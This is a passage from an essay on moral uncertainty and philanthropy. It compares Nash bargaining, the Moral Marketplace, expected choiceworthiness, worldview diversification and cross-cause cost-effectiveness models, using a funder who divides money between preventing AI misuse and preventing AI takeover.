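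Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a different disagreement point. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each group of delegates owns a share of the budget in proportion to the credence in its view, and spends it as it likes unless the groups agree on something better. Plant (2022) had earlier explored a similar kind of internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*. If the funder adopts this disagreement point, the longtermist delegates spend their 30% of the budget on takeover and the others spend their 70% on misuse. With linear returns, any other split that is better for one group is worse for the other, so the groups have no deal to make and the 30% split stands.

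The table shows what happens with other disagreement points when her credence in longtermism is 30%.

| If the delegates fail to agree | Share for takeover |
|---|---|
| She does nothing | 51% |
| Each group spends its own share | 30% |
| A lottery weighted by credence picks one view to decide | 30% |
| The more probable view decides | 0% |

In the last row, the present-generation delegates will get everything they want if the talks fail, so they reject every offer. The funder's ethical credences and her estimates of lives saved are the same in all four rows. The division depends heavily on the disagreement point (the outcome if the talks fail), and neither of her ethical views determines which one to use.

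Doing nothing seems hard to defend as the default. A funder whose delegates were deadlocked would not let the money sit idle, but the 51% figure assumes that she would. Giving each group its own share is a more natural default for a divisible budget. But it assumes that a proportional split is fair, and someone who doubts that has no reason to accept it as the starting point for a negotiation.

The Moral Marketplace improves on a plain split when the delegates would otherwise work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between the view that more births are good and the view that they are bad. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. On both views, malaria nets do some good, though less than the charity that view favors, so the delegates agree to spend all her savings on nets.

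Something similar could happen with AI policy. Suppose longtermist delegates would spend part of their share campaigning for strict regulation, and present-generation delegates would spend part of theirs opposing it because it might delay new cures. If the campaigns would cancel out, both groups should agree to drop them and spend the money on preventing catastrophes.

### Options that nobody would choose

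Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think an option that is worse than some alternative on every view should not affect the result. They imagine a grant-maker who is deciding between several good proposals when he receives one to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. They think he should divide his money as if the rat proposal had never arrived.

Whether bargaining respects this depends on the disagreement point. Suppose the funder sets that point at the worst result on each view. If misuse and takeover are the only options on her list, takeover gets 30% of the effort. If she adds doing nothing, it gets 51%. If she also adds funding the reckless laboratory, it gets only 2.5%. Funding the laboratory is so bad for the future that avoiding it already gives the longtermist delegates most of what they want, so they are in a weak position to bargain for more.

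Greaves and Cotton-Barratt solve this by excluding any option that is worse than some single alternative on every view, then finding the worst remaining result on each view. This leaves misuse, takeover and splits between them, so the share returns to 30% and stays there. They note that the same restriction works for MEC with normalization, which gives the views equal influence. In the worked case, it would stop extra options from moving the threshold away from 50%, so neither approach has an advantage here.

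### Would a coin toss be just as good?

Bargaining can recommend splitting a budget even when returns are linear, which is one reason to prefer it to MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this advantage is weaker than it looks, because the Nash product depends only on each option's expected gain under each moral view. Giving takeover 51% of the budget is therefore no better than a lottery with a 51% chance of spending everything on takeover and a 49% chance of spending everything on misuse.

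They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount. If the coin toss seems worse, they argue, that is probably because returns diminish, in which case MEC can recommend a split too. Otherwise, the desire to split may just be a mistake.

They consider the reply that if many donors tossed coins, the total would still be divided between the causes. But that would solve a coordination problem among donors, and they think the funder should first work out how to handle her own uncertainty. This seems right, and the Moral Marketplace has much the same problem. Its delegates keep the 30% split in the worked case because it is the default, but they would consider a lottery with a 30% chance of funding work on takeover just as good.

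### One decision or several?

The most serious problem for bargaining may be that the result depends on how many decisions the delegates consider at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds.

They describe Jenny, who has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or spend it on reducing extinction risk. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is far better than helping the homeless. On the common-sense view, killing is far worse, and helping the homeless is slightly better. If the delegates bargain over each choice separately, with the worst result on each view as the disagreement point, she should toss a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, she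 should let the two people die and spend the money on extinction risk, which is nearly the best result on both views.

The funder could face the same problem. Suppose she has a second budget, which could save 10 million living people if spent on vaccines or 10 billion future people if spent on refuges. Each group of delegates owns a share of both budgets. If they consider the budgets separately, 30% of the first goes to preventing takeover and 30% of the second goes to refuges. In total, this saves 10.4 million living people and 20 billion future people.

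If they consider the budgets together, they can trade. The option with the highest Nash product spends 80% of the first budget on takeover and all of the second on vaccines, which saves about 12.4 million living people and 37 billion future people. Both groups are better off, but takeover's share of the AI budget rises from 30% to 80% because of a decision about vaccines. MEC would give the same advice however she grouped the budgets.

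She could consider everything at once, but nobody can list all the choices they will ever make. Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma with their parliament. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse on every view than some other series. If it takes them all together, the problem is too complicated to solve. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

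Newberry and Ord's parliament can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of the delegates rank A above B above C, another third rank B above C above A, and the rest rank C above A above B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect but, given Beckstead's work on tiny probabilities, also close to unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

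Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that small worlds are the main challenge for bargaining theories. They think that when someone faces several choices, it is appropriate, at first sight, to give priority in each choice to the views on which that choice matters more than the other choices. For the funder, this could mean giving longtermists more say over AI and less over vaccines. This approach seems sensible, but she still needs a rough idea of what other decisions she will face and how much is at stake in them according to each view.

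### Fanaticism and the case for MEC

If the disagreement point is doing nothing, bargaining gives no money to preventing takeover until the funder's credence in longtermism is above 5.9%. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a credence of 1 in 20,000 is enough for preventing takeover to get all the money. Bargaining is clearly less fanatical than MEC, at least in this case.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude, however, that a view with very low credence can still win under Nash bargaining if the disagreement point is terrible on the more probable view and hardly worse than the other options on the improbable one. Suppose the funder has only 1% credence in longtermism, and a failure to agree would kill 221 million people alive today without affecting the future. The Nash product would then be highest with the whole budget going to takeover, because the present-generation delegates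 would have so much to lose from deadlock that they would concede everything.

Nothing like this would happen in a real budget dispute. The Moral Marketplace also rules it out, because the present-generation delegates can always refuse a deal and spend their 99% on misuse. This seems the best argument for giving each group its own share.

The drawback of this protection is that a bargaining funder cannot give longtermism more influence on the grounds that the future is larger than she thought, even if she is confident that a life has the same value on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that bargaining can still respond to stakes in another sense. When the delegates consider several decisions together, a view has more influence over those that are unusually important by its own standards. But this brings back the problem of deciding which decisions to consider together.

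In the 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer MEC, mainly because of the coin toss and the problem of small worlds. They add that fanaticism is the most plausible reason to disagree with them. They softened their conclusion in the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), where they call it an open question whether bargaining or MEC is better.

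In both versions, they are mainly comparing bargaining with normalized MEC. Their preference is therefore weak support for MEC on the natural scale.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply to the broader argument for MEC, which relies on an analogy between moral and factual uncertainty. They think someone torn between moral views should look for a good compromise, while someone unsure of the facts should look for a good gamble. They note that MacAskill once described moral uncertainty as a problem of finding the best compromise among theories. This gives a reason to take bargaining seriously, though they don't claim it refutes MEC. The reason is less persuasive for a funder whose two views already share a unit, because her uncertainty is easier to treat as a gamble over lives.

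### The Moral Parliament Tool

In 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, software that lets people compare these methods. Users choose a set of worldviews, assign delegates to them and pick a rule for dividing money among charitable projects.

A worldview in the tool is a set of numbers between 0 and 1. Some represent how much it matters whether the beneficiaries are humans or other animals, and whether they are alive now, will exist soon or will exist in the far future. Others cover the importance of preventing harm compared with creating benefits, what makes a life go well, and how much risk is acceptable. One of the worldviews, Person-Affecting Consequentialism, counts only individuals who exist now, so it closely resembles the present-generation view.

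The 19 projects are hypothetical. Each has a profile of who would benefit and how, a scale (how much good it would do if it succeeded and the user valued all of its effects), and probabilities of succeeding, failing and backfiring. The tool combines these with the worldviews' numbers to score each project under each worldview, then applies the rule.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism (EA) community, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 community survey, about 67% identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. The researchers gave two thirds of the delegates to utilitarian views, a quarter of them to versions that count only the avoidance of suffering. The other third held views further from utilitarianism and included a large group of egalitarians,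 who represented people who focus on animals. The delegates then considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Following the most probable worldview | Strongly towards catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
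| Moral Marketplace | Spread most widely |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as Moral Marketplace |

Under ranked-choice voting, delegates rank single projects, and the tool repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first choices, so one project always gets the whole budget. Under approval voting, delegates vote for every budget split they find good enough. The last two rules gave similar results because the tool's Nash bargaining uses each worldview's own share as the disagreement point, and the delegates rarely found a deal that improved on it.

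The tool assumes diminishing returns by default, which accounts for some of the spreading, but Rethink Priorities found the same general patterns with linear returns. The results are still a poor guide to where real money should go. The survey did not ask about most of the details in a worldview, and the researchers chose default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. They say they often struggled to agree on the numbers.

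Those numbers can matter as much as the rule. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to win support for safety laws. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers multiplied its scale by ten, it did well under MEC and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting. Nash bargaining can respond to this change and still ignore units, because the change improved one project relative to the others, whereas a change of unit affects all of a view's scores equally.

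Approval voting also requires an arbitrary choice, the threshold for approval. By default, the tool's delegates approve any division that is at least 80% as good as their ideal one. In the worked case, the present-generation delegates would then approve giving takeover up to 40% of the budget, but the longtermists would approve only splits that give it at least 77.5%. No split would satisfy both groups, so the 70 present-generation delegates would outvote the longtermists. If the threshold fell to 68%, everyone would approve giving takeover 64%. That split would win whatever the funder's credences were, as long as both groups had at least one delegate.

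*Metanormative Methods*, Rethink Priorities' guide to the tool's rules, discusses when bargaining is likely to produce more than a simple split of the budget. As a rule of thumb, delegates will agree on a compromise project only if it is at least half as good as each side's favourite. The guide mentions pandemic prevention as something that both longtermists and people focused on the near term might value. In the worked case, 70% of the budget is behind one view, so a compromise project would have to be more than 85% as good as misuse work on the present-generation view, but only 38% as good as takeover work on the longtermist view.

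Rethink Priorities thinks wagers could be more common than compromises, although the tool cannot model deals over time. Suppose the funder expects to learn within a few years whether money can do much to prevent a takeover. Her delegates could agree to give takeover prevention more than its share if the evidence is encouraging and less if it is discouraging. Longtermist and present-generation delegates could both expect to save more of the lives they care about, because the longtermists would get extra money when it was most useful to them and the others would get it when the longtermists had little use for it.

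## What if each view gets its own share of the budget?

In worldview diversification, a funder gives each worldview she finds plausible a share of the budget and spends that share by the worldview's standards. If her credence in longtermism is 30%, she might put 30% of her money in a longtermist fund and 70% in a present-generation fund. In the worked case, the longtermist fund would pay for work on takeover and the present-generation fund for work on misuse. Together, the funds would save an expected 3.4 million living people and 17 billion future people.

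The Moral Marketplace uses the same split as its starting point for bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that donors were already distributing billions of dollars in roughly this way before philosophers examined the practice.

### Why not use a single measure?

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organization he co-founded, supported several very different causes at once. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These can include moral beliefs, beliefs about facts, and beliefs about how to handle uncertainty, so a worldview is broader than an ethical view.

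He begins with the case against dividing the money. A good malaria charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to persuade companies to stop using caged hens could spare over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity if a year matters equally for hens and humans, and no good at all if hens don't matter. It would be a strange coincidence if the two causes did about equal good.

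On any measure that applies to all the causes, one will probably be far ahead of the others. A donor also has less reason than an investor to diversify, because bankruptcy harms an investor beyond the money lost, and failing to do any good brings no similar extra harm.

Karnofsky's first reason for dividing the money anyway is diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes like AI risk and farm animal welfare, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one. Putting the whole budget there doubles that to 10, while an equal split does 5 + 9 = 14.

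Splitting the budget works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value, as Karnofsky accepts. In his example, concentrating the money beats an equal split once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. The worked case is near that limit, since a funder using MEC with 30% credence in longtermism scores takeover about nine times as high as misuse. If returns to both programmes diminished at Karnofsky's rate and the whole-budget figures stayed the same, she would spend about 96% on takeover. The 4% for misuse would be mainly for the sake of future people, who account for nearly all of misuse's score too.

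His second reason doesn't need a common measure. Ten people with different values who don't yet know which of them will end up rich might agree that whoever does will split the money equally among all their favourite causes. At Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns, a tenth of the fortune does half as much good as the whole. The rich person therefore still does half the good she could have done by her own standards, and each of the others sees half the good the whole fortune would have done for their cause, instead of none. If returns were linear, though, they would do equally well on average by letting whoever became rich keep everything.

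The remaining reasons are practical. An organization with staff in several causes can move money quickly if it changes its mind, and can advise donors who disagree with it. If it funded only long shots in one cause, it might never have a success to learn from. Karnofsky thinks these advantages apply mainly to large funders. He doesn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

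A single measure can also be unfair to people who distrust it. Some donors prefer near-term causes because they don't trust calculations that multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers. If the funder assigns their worry a probability and puts it into the same kind of calculation, she has already assumed they are wrong.

She may also want to take an exceptional opportunity even when the stakes are larger on another view. Suppose a vaccine plant would save 2 million living people for 1% of the budget, with no effect on the far future. That is half as many as she could save by spending the entire budget on misuse. But under MEC with 30% credence in longtermism, that 1% scores 135 million if spent on takeover and 2 million if spent on the plant. So she would have to turn the plant down, but a separate present-generation fund could pay for it.

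By 2018, Open Philanthropy was planning a longtermist fund and two near-term funds, one for humans only and one that included animals. It expected to put at least half of its money into longtermist work and about a tenth into straightforward charity, such as well-tested health programmes. It planned to consider its credence in each worldview, how much was at stake and how good the opportunities were, so its approach was a compromise between shares proportional to credence and a common measure.

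### Where do misuse and takeover fit in practice?

*Worldview Diversification*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists four worldviews that guide the organization's advice and grants: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. The organization divides money according to how credible it finds each one overall, but says it has no precise formula.

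The page gives more weight than Karnofsky's essay did to the claim that worldviews are incommensurable, meaning they share no scale. Coefficient Giving rejects even the value of saving a life today as a common unit. It argues that a worldview that values social bonds and reciprocity among living people differs in kind from one that adds up welfare over millions of years. The organization admits that this position is controversial and that dividing the money will not maximize impact by any single standard.

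The argument suits a funder who favours living people because of her ties to them, but it is much less convincing for one who is unsure only about whose lives count.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for the two areas closest to takeover and misuse.

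| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Its global health work is growing too. Coefficient Giving recently committed $1 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, which evaluates health and poverty charities.

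In 2025, AI work received more than five times as much as biosecurity, but this is only a rough guide to how Coefficient Giving ranks takeover and misuse. Its biosecurity team deals with AI misuse. In a 2026 call for proposals, the organization warns that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons. But the team also works on engineered pathogens that have nothing to do with AI, and money for AI security may help against misuse as well as takeover. In its call for AI governance proposals, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the organization lists the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI among the risks it wants to reduce.

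AI and biosecurity both belong to the organization's work on global catastrophic risks, so dividing money among its four worldviews does not determine how much should go to each area. A funder who copied the arrangement would still need another method to choose between misuse and takeover within one fund.

Her present-generation fund might not pay for either kind of AI work. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.025 lives per $100, bednets save a life for $4,000. Misuse work beats bednets at saving living people only if it can save 4 million of them for less than $16 billion, assuming bednets would stay as effective at that level of spending. The worked case avoids this problem by allowing only two uses for the money.

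The growth in spending also shows how hard it is to base shares on diminishing returns. In 2016, Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in an area like AI risk over the next decade or so, and that returns would fall sharply above that amount. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year and says its main constraint is staff time. His guess may have been right in 2016, when the field was much smaller.

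### Treating each view as an owner

A funder who divides her money in proportion to her credences needs a reason to think this division is right. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* offers a theory that supports it. In his example, a banker has 60% credence in a moral theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. It seems appropriate for her to give 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to climate change. But if on each theory the favoured cause is five times as valuable as the other, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires her to give everything to global health.

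Lloyd proposes imagining an owner for each theory, with a share of the banker's money equal to her credence in that theory. The owners can spend their shares on anything the banker could, and they can trade or sign contracts with one another. Each is certain that his theory is true, and cares about the overall result as well as what his own money does. The banker should carry out the combined result of the owners' choices after they have made all their deals.

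He defends this by comparing moral uncertainty with scarcity. When people with different aims want the same limited resources, one way to resolve the conflict is to give everyone a fair share and let them trade. Under ideal conditions, they trade only when it benefits both sides. The comparison makes a good case for letting the owners trade, but a weaker one for using credence to measure a fair share. Using credence seems to depend on the intuition that the banker should split her donations.

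That intuition could be a bias. Lloyd notes that people whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings in bonds, while people offered four stock funds and one bond fund often do the reverse. Splitting donations might be a similar mistake to this poor way of investing. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any intuition he has for splitting money when unsure about facts, but this will do little to persuade readers who don't share his intuition about moral uncertainty.

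Proportional shares at least avoid the investors' particular mistake, because dividing a view into several variants doesn't change its total share.

The Moral Marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues requires every view to include a measure of how much better one option is than another. Lloyd's theory can include views that only rank the options, and views that are especially cautious about risk, because it chooses among possible deals by a different rule, Position Maximin. This rule considers only deals that every owner accepts and that can't be improved for one owner without making another worse off. It then picks the deal that ranks as high as possible for whichever owner is least satisfied. With two owners and a single line of possible deals between them, this is the halfway point.

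Both theories also need to cover choices that can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a flooding mine with 10 giraffes trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can use her bricks to block either shaft, which saves all the animals in it, but those in the other drown. If she does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If she splits her bricks between the shafts, every animal dies.

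She is evenly split between a view on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe and one on which it counts a quarter as much. Using the bricks in proportion to her credences would be absurd. Instead, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a lottery that gives each view an equal chance of deciding, and let the two sides make a deal beforehand. The lottery is worth 15 giraffes on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Doing nothing is worth 18 and 9, so both sides agree to do nothing.

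When the sides can't agree on one action, the theory could require her either to hold the lottery or to take whichever action would be most likely to win it. The three authors leave open which version is better. An AI laboratory deciding whether to release a model may face this kind of choice. If it takes the most likely winner whenever there is no deal, the less probable view then has no influence, even if the release would be catastrophic according to that view.

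If the funder can divide her budget, separate funds protect well against fanaticism. With a 1 in 20,000 credence in longtermism, she would spend only $50 of every $1 million on takeover. But as with bargaining, the size of the future doesn't affect the split.

### What do separate funds waste?

The main objection to separate funds is that they can leave both views worse off than they need to be. One way this happens is through fixed annual budgets. Suppose the funder puts the same amount into each fund every year, and an extra $1 million would have these effects:

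| | In the misuse fund | In the takeover fund |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Saves 200 living people | Saves 1 million future people |
| Second year | Saves 100 living people | Saves 3 million future people |

By not moving money between the funds in the first year, she acts as if saving one living person were worth as much as saving 5,000 future people. In the second year, she acts as if it were worth as much as saving 30,000, though only her opportunities have changed, not the value of people. If she moved $1 million from takeover to misuse in the first year and moved $1 million back in the second, she would save 100 more living people and 2 million more future people without spending more.

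But a funder with only one ethical view would also waste money if she spent a fixed amount every year regardless of the opportunities. Here, the takeover fund could save $1 million for the second year, and the misuse fund could borrow $1 million from its future budget to spend in the first. This would produce the same gains without a deal between the two funds.

A programme that serves both views creates a problem that saving and borrowing can't solve. Suppose the funder could spend her budget on making AI companies' computers much more secure, which would make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model and for the model to escape. Spending everything on this programme would save 3.5 million living people and 40 billion future people. The 70/30 split saves 3.4 million and 17 billion, so the shared programme is better on both views.

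Neither fund would choose the shared programme on its own, because the present-generation fund can save more living people per dollar through misuse work, and the longtermist fund can save more future people per dollar through takeover work. The table shows what happens if one or both funds switch to the shared programme.

| Who switches to the shared programme | Living people saved | Future people saved |
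|---|---|---|
| Neither fund | 3.4 million | 17 billion |
| Only the present-generation fund | 3.05 million | 41.5 billion |
| Only the longtermist fund | 3.85 million | 15.5 billion |
| Both funds | 3.5 million | 40 billion |

The two funds face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by its own standards if it doesn't switch, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both switched. Managers who followed their instructions perfectly would therefore miss the better outcome.

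The funder could avoid it by using one exchange rate between living and future people for every decision. If that rate were between about 3,300 and 70,000 future people per living person, she would spend everything on the shared programme. At a higher rate she would spend it all on work against misuse, and at a lower rate on work against takeover. She would never choose the 70/30 split.

MEC also uses a single rate. With 30% credence in longtermism, saving one living person is worth as much as saving only 3.3 future people, so she would spend everything on preventing takeover. That would save 2 million living people, 1.4 million fewer than the split, so it is worse on the present-generation view. The objection still gives her a good reason to look for options that are better than the split on both views.

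### Can the two views trade?

Lloyd's theory and the Moral Marketplace both answer the objection by letting the views make deals. The shared programme is a compromise: each side gives up its favourite option for one that both prefer to spending their shares separately. They can still put some of the money elsewhere. In the version of Nash bargaining that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, the sides have equal bargaining power because the credence in each view has already determined its share of the money. They would then put 77% of the budget into the shared programme and 23% into misuse, saving 3.6 million living people and 32 billion future people. Lloyd's rule would put about 70% into the shared programme and the rest into misuse.

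Neither deal pays for any work aimed only at takeover. Both also imply that saving one living person is worth as much as saving 70,000 future people, because at any other exchange rate, putting all the money into either misuse or the shared programme would be better. That rate comes entirely from the available options, so a better programme could change it even if the funder's beliefs about the value of people stayed the same.

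Someone who thinks the views have no common unit can accept this, since market prices also change when new goods arrive. It is more awkward for a funder whose two views both count lives. She could ask herself directly how much future people matter compared with living ones, so it seems odd to settle the question by imagining a negotiation.

When the two sides' favourite projects interfere with each other, as rival campaigns over AI regulation would, the sides can agree to drop both. Alternatively, each side could keep its project and spend a little to offset the harm the project does by the other side's standards.

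Deals over time may be more valuable because they don't require a project that both sides like. Lloyd gives an example with two equally credible theories and a budget of 100 units in each of two periods. One theory has its best opportunity in the first period and the other in the second. If each side spends half of each budget as it likes, both score 750. If each side controls the whole budget in the period that matters more to it, both score 1,100.

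The funder could arrange a loan on the same principle. Suppose she has the same budget this year and next, and money for takeover does 1.5 times as much good this year, perhaps because early research shapes how companies build later systems. The longtermist fund borrows 25% of this year's budget from the present-generation fund and repays 30% of next year's. These are the totals over both years:

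| | Living people saved | Future people saved |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 7.1 million | 41 billion |
| The longtermist fund repays the loan | 7.45 million | 44 billion |
| The longtermist fund never repays | 6.85 million | 56 billion |

Both sides gain if the longtermist fund repays. But when the debt falls due, its managers could do much more good by their own standards if they kept the money. They might sincerely believe that a new danger was more urgent than repayment. If they grew more alarmed about AI every year, they could keep asking for new loans and end up with most of the budget, which the separate funds were supposed to prevent.

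A single funder can enforce the deal because she controls both funds. Separate donors would need a contract, or would have to care enough about their reputations to keep their promises. Donors and organizations in the same movement may also cooperate because a scandal in one cause could drive supporters away from the others. This shared risk gives the weaker party some leverage, though probably not enough to secure a large loan.

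Even a single funder might have good reason not to collect the debt. Lloyd asks what should happen if someone loses confidence in a moral theory after its share of the budget has been lent to another. He argues that she should recalculate the whole series of deals using her current credences and evidence, because views she has given up should not control what she does now. If her credence in the present-generation view fell from 70% to 10%, its claim to repayment would shrink too.

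This is sensible when the owners are imaginary, since nobody suffers when one of them loses out. But if a foundation has hired staff and encouraged charities to expand based on a promised budget, it may owe those people something even after it stops believing in the view that led it to fund them.

Deals over time also bring back the question of how many decisions to consider together. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should consider whole plans she can decide on now. For example, she can decide on this year's AI and vaccine budgets together, but she can't settle everything she will do for the rest of her life. This is less arbitrary than considering every choice separately, but the size of each view's share still depends on how far ahead she can plan, which has nothing to do with whether either view is true.

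### Has she divided the money along the right lines?

Trading helps only if the funds represent the moral views the funder is unsure between. She could easily make the mistake of setting up a misuse fund and a takeover fund, which represent causes instead. If she learned that a misuse catastrophe had a 20% chance of being permanent, the longtermist view would favour misuse work in the worked case, and a longtermist fund could move its money there. A takeover fund would keep funding takeover work, even though neither view ranked it first.

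It is hard to define the funds by ethical view. One objection to Open Philanthropy's plan for a near-term fund that counted only humans is that someone who wants to reduce suffering soon has no obvious reason to ignore animals. If she includes them, hen welfare campaigns may look far better than malaria nets. The best case for global health might instead be that healthier people reliably make their societies more capable, with lasting benefits that nobody has to predict in detail.

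On this account, the funder should have one fund for relieving suffering, another for reliably increasing what people can do, and a third for long shots with enormous payoffs. Most takeover work would presumably belong with the long shots. Disease surveillance might belong with the reliable improvements, since it helps against natural outbreaks as well as AI misuse. Refuges for surviving an engineered pandemic would be another long shot, so misuse work would draw on at least two funds.

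This division may not be better. A fund for increasing human capacities might neglect the poorest people if others were likely to contribute more to the economy, or try to raise birth rates instead of preventing infant deaths. Many supporters of global health would object to both, because they want to save children mainly for the children's own sake, whatever they later contribute.

The funder's doubts in the worked case may not all be about ethics. Suppose only 30 points of her 70% credence belong to the view that future people don't count, and the other 40 to the view that they do count but nobody can predict what will help them. The second view also counts as part of a worldview in Karnofsky's broad sense, and its fund would help living people. Misuse would therefore still get 70% of the budget and takeover 30%.

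If she defines the funds by ethics alone, every view on which future people count goes into the same fund, which now has 70% of the money. Within that fund, the doubt about prediction becomes a factual question. There is a 3 in 7 chance that her estimates of future benefits are worth acting on, and otherwise she treats those benefits as zero. This lowers the expected benefit of takeover work from 45 billion future lives to about 19 billion, and that of misuse work from 5 billion to about 2 billion. Takeover work still has the larger expected benefit, so it now gets the fund's 70% of the budget.

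People who distrust such estimates could fairly complain that the second arrangement uses the very method they reject. Giving them a separate fund avoids this. But if she gave every doubt about a method its own fund, she could protect almost any project from evidence that it doesn't work. It seems reasonable to give the doubters a fund if they can say what would change their minds, and to treat their doubt as an ordinary probability if they are really disputing the chance that takeover work will succeed.

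## What do cross-cause cost-effectiveness models recommend?

The worked case stipulates how many lives each programme would save. A real funder has to estimate those numbers, and she may also want to compare work on misuse and takeover with other uses of her money, such as malaria nets. A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model estimates, in a common unit, how much good a dollar does in very different causes. Rethink Priorities, which made the Moral Parliament Tool, has built two such models. It published the first in 2023 as a research aid, and it uses the second, from 2026, to allocate real donations.

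### The 2023 model

The 2023 model compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy life they gained per $1,000. Users entered a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. The software drew a value at random from each range, calculated the result, and repeated this 150,000 times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible results as well as an average.

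Chance also determined whether each simulated project worked. In most simulations of an existential-risk project, the money made no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one happened anyway. In some, the project saved civilization, and in others it backfired and caused an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings gave AI projects a significant chance of backfiring.

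By default, the model counted only the next thousand years and assumed that people stayed on Earth, but users could extend it to a future in which humanity settles the galaxy. The value of existential-risk work then depended mostly on how long humanity would last and how fast it would spread through space. Including any chance of fast expansion, however small, put existential-risk work far ahead of everything else. But a few extreme results affected the average so much that it could be positive in one run of 150,000 simulations and negative in the next, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations.

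This problem isn't visible in the worked case, which assumes that takeover work saves 4.5×10^10 future lives. In a simulation, that number depends on the highest values the modeler allows for a few quantities about which almost nothing is known, and it can also depend on how those quantities are related. The 2023 model drew each one independently, but Rethink Priorities noted that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity spreads quickly, their expected value might be hugely negative.

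A companion report evaluated existential-risk work on an outlook closer to the present-generation view, counting only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years. In it, Rethink Priorities considered twelve scenarios for how a $100 million project might turn out. In two of them, the project had a 90% chance of changing the risk of extinction and, if it succeeded, lowered that risk by between 0.005 and 0.05 percentage points per $1 billion. These two scenarios differed only in the chance that any change would be for the better, which was 90% in one and 55% in the other.

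The first project gained an average of 188 healthy years per $1,000 and the second 88, compared with 19 for malaria nets. But for a donor with even a slight extra aversion to wasting her money or doing harm, the project with the 55% chance was worse than doing nothing, while the other remained worthwhile. A funder who suspects that AI safety research might speed up dangerous systems therefore has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

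### How the 2026 model works

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight existing funds. Two of them, GiveWell's All Grants Fund and a fund that fights lead poisoning, work on global health. Three work on animal welfare. The other three work on global catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio on biosecurity, and two Longview Philanthropy funds on AI and nuclear weapons. The model behind the fund also runs Donor Compass, a website that recommends a split based on a short quiz about the user's values. An advanced mode lets users change all the inputs.

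The model starts with simulations of what each fund achieves, measured in that fund's own units, such as years of human life saved or years of hen suffering prevented. The researchers sort these effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years from now.

The next step is to define worldviews. In the launch version, a worldview consists mainly of a moral weight for each kind of benefit, a factor between 0 and 1 for each period, and a risk profile. For each kind of benefit, a fund scores

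score = moral weight × sum over periods of (benefit in the period × factor for the period)

and its total is the sum of these scores. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 units of life in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third and 65 in the fourth. With factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and a moral weight of 1, this comes to about 12,900. Adding the benefits from less disability and higher incomes brings the total to about 20,000.

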